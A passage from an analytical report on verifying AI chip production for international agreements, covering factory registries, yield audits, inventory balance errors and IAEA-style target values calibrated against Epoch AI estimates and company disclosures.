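The row for yields assumes that the analyst estimates production from silicon wafers, and that the 8 per cent shared error combines a 6 per cent error in yields with a 5.3 per cent error in the number of wafers. The audit reduces the error in yields to 1 per cent. The row for factory records assumes a random error of 1 per cent per line and a shared error of 0.5 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, but the ranking of the rows would change only if the records were very poor or nearly all the error came from yields.

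Several proposals for AI agreements include factory output records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a registry of chipmakers' and factories' production volumes, technical specifications and sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds factory inspections with inventory audits, and a chain of custody in which firms document each transfer of components.

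Such records would include chips that never appear in revenue. When the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Smaller makers also have unsold chips. Cambricon sold 8 per cent fewer units in 2025 than it produced.

The registry would need to record finished chips when they leave the factory. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip ships, so at 3 million chips a year, about 460,000 would be in packaging at any time. If the registry instead counted chips at the start of packaging, the numbers in packaging at the beginning and end of the year would cancel out as long as production was steady. If output doubled during the year, they would not cancel, and some chips still on the production line would appear in the balance as missing.

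A factory outside the registry would be a more serious problem, because its whole output would be missing from the balance. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today because the factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years.

Audited yields would be a good second choice if factories refused to release output figures. The die yield is the most important figure to audit. Packaging yields for the older version of the CoWoS process are already known to be between 95 and 99 per cent. An audit would not improve an estimate that starts from revenue, because the main shared error in that estimate is in prices.

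Improving a stock count that is already accurate to 0.5 per cent has almost no effect on sigma. Replacing an estimated opening stock with a count reduces sigma from 569 to 258, but the balance then cannot detect chips that were hidden before the count. If factory records for past years were as good as the new ones, sigma with an estimated opening stock would be about 82, and the balance would still include old hidden chips.

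Inspectors may be able to count chips while verifying how they are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters.

Once factory records are in place, retirements account for 74 per cent of the remaining variance. If inspectors watched owners destroy most retired chips, and this cut the error in retirements from 30 to 5 per cent, sigma would fall from 70 to 37. Before factory records were in place, the same work would have reduced sigma only from 258 to 251.

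### Target values for chip estimates

The IAEA's International Target Values come mostly from decades of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. A similar table for chips would list a random and a shared error for each way of estimating production, such as dividing revenue by price or counting wafers. To fill it in, someone would have to collect repeated pairs of estimates and verified counts.

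Only three rough pairs of estimates and company figures exist so far, and none of the counts is independently verified. Epoch AI's estimates were 1.08 times Nvidia's figure for Hopper chips, 0.85 times its figure for Blackwell chips and 1.79 times Amazon's figure for Trainium2. The root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale is 0.35, or a factor of about 1.4, but it falls to 0.13 without Trainium2. A target value based on these pairs would therefore depend almost entirely on whether it included Trainium2.

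The Trainium2 pair is also the only one in which the estimate came before the disclosure. About a week before Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI still had a note in its table that it was relatively confident more than 2 million Trainium2 chips had shipped. The Hopper estimate is partly fitted to Nvidia's figure. When Epoch AI fixed a coding error that had made its prices too high, its estimate rose above that figure. It then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. A table of target values should include only estimates published before the company disclosed its count.

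Both sides also have to count the same thing. Nvidia's chief executive spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted each package's two dies separately, so the comparable figure was 3 million. Amazon said more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or in operation. Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity and the uncertain date could add an error of about 10 per cent.

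The apparent accuracy also depends on the unit. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model in January 2026, the estimated number of chips rose by 5 per cent but their estimated computing power rose by 36 per cent, because the new version included more of the powerful chips. Chip counts and H100-equivalents would therefore need separate target values.

Comparing two estimates is easier than obtaining a verified count, but it is less informative. Epoch AI compares its figures for CoWoS packaging with those of the bank JP Morgan:

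| Designer | Year | Epoch AI (wafers) | JP Morgan (wafers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | +9% |
| AMD | 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | +6% |
| Google | 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | −27% |
| Google | 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | −16% |

The differences vary much more between designers than between years. If we treat each designer as a group, as analysts do with inspections of a nuclear plant, the random standard deviation is about 6 per cent and the shared one is about 20 per cent. With only two groups, the estimate of the shared standard deviation is little better than a guess. Part of it may not be error, because JP Morgan's figures for Google cover all the custom chips of Google's supplier, Broadcom.

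A useful table would need many more groups. To estimate a shared error to within about 25 per cent, analysts would need at least nine independent draws of it. If a maker's price assumption changes once a year, they would need nine years of data from one maker, or three years from three makers whose errors are similar in size.

Factories in a registry could supply the verified counts, but inspectors would then need estimates only for makers outside the registry, such as Huawei. A target value based on Nvidia's data would probably be too small for those makers. Inspectors would need at least a few verified counts from Chinese factories to test that.

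Until such data exist, experts could propose provisional values, as they do for the IAEA when it has too few records. The 6 per cent random and 7.5 per cent shared errors for Nvidia's chips in 2024 would be reasonable starting values for large makers that report their revenue in detail. For makers that publish little, the evidence supports an error of at least 25 per cent, and inspectors should treat the whole error as shared until repeated counts show otherwise.
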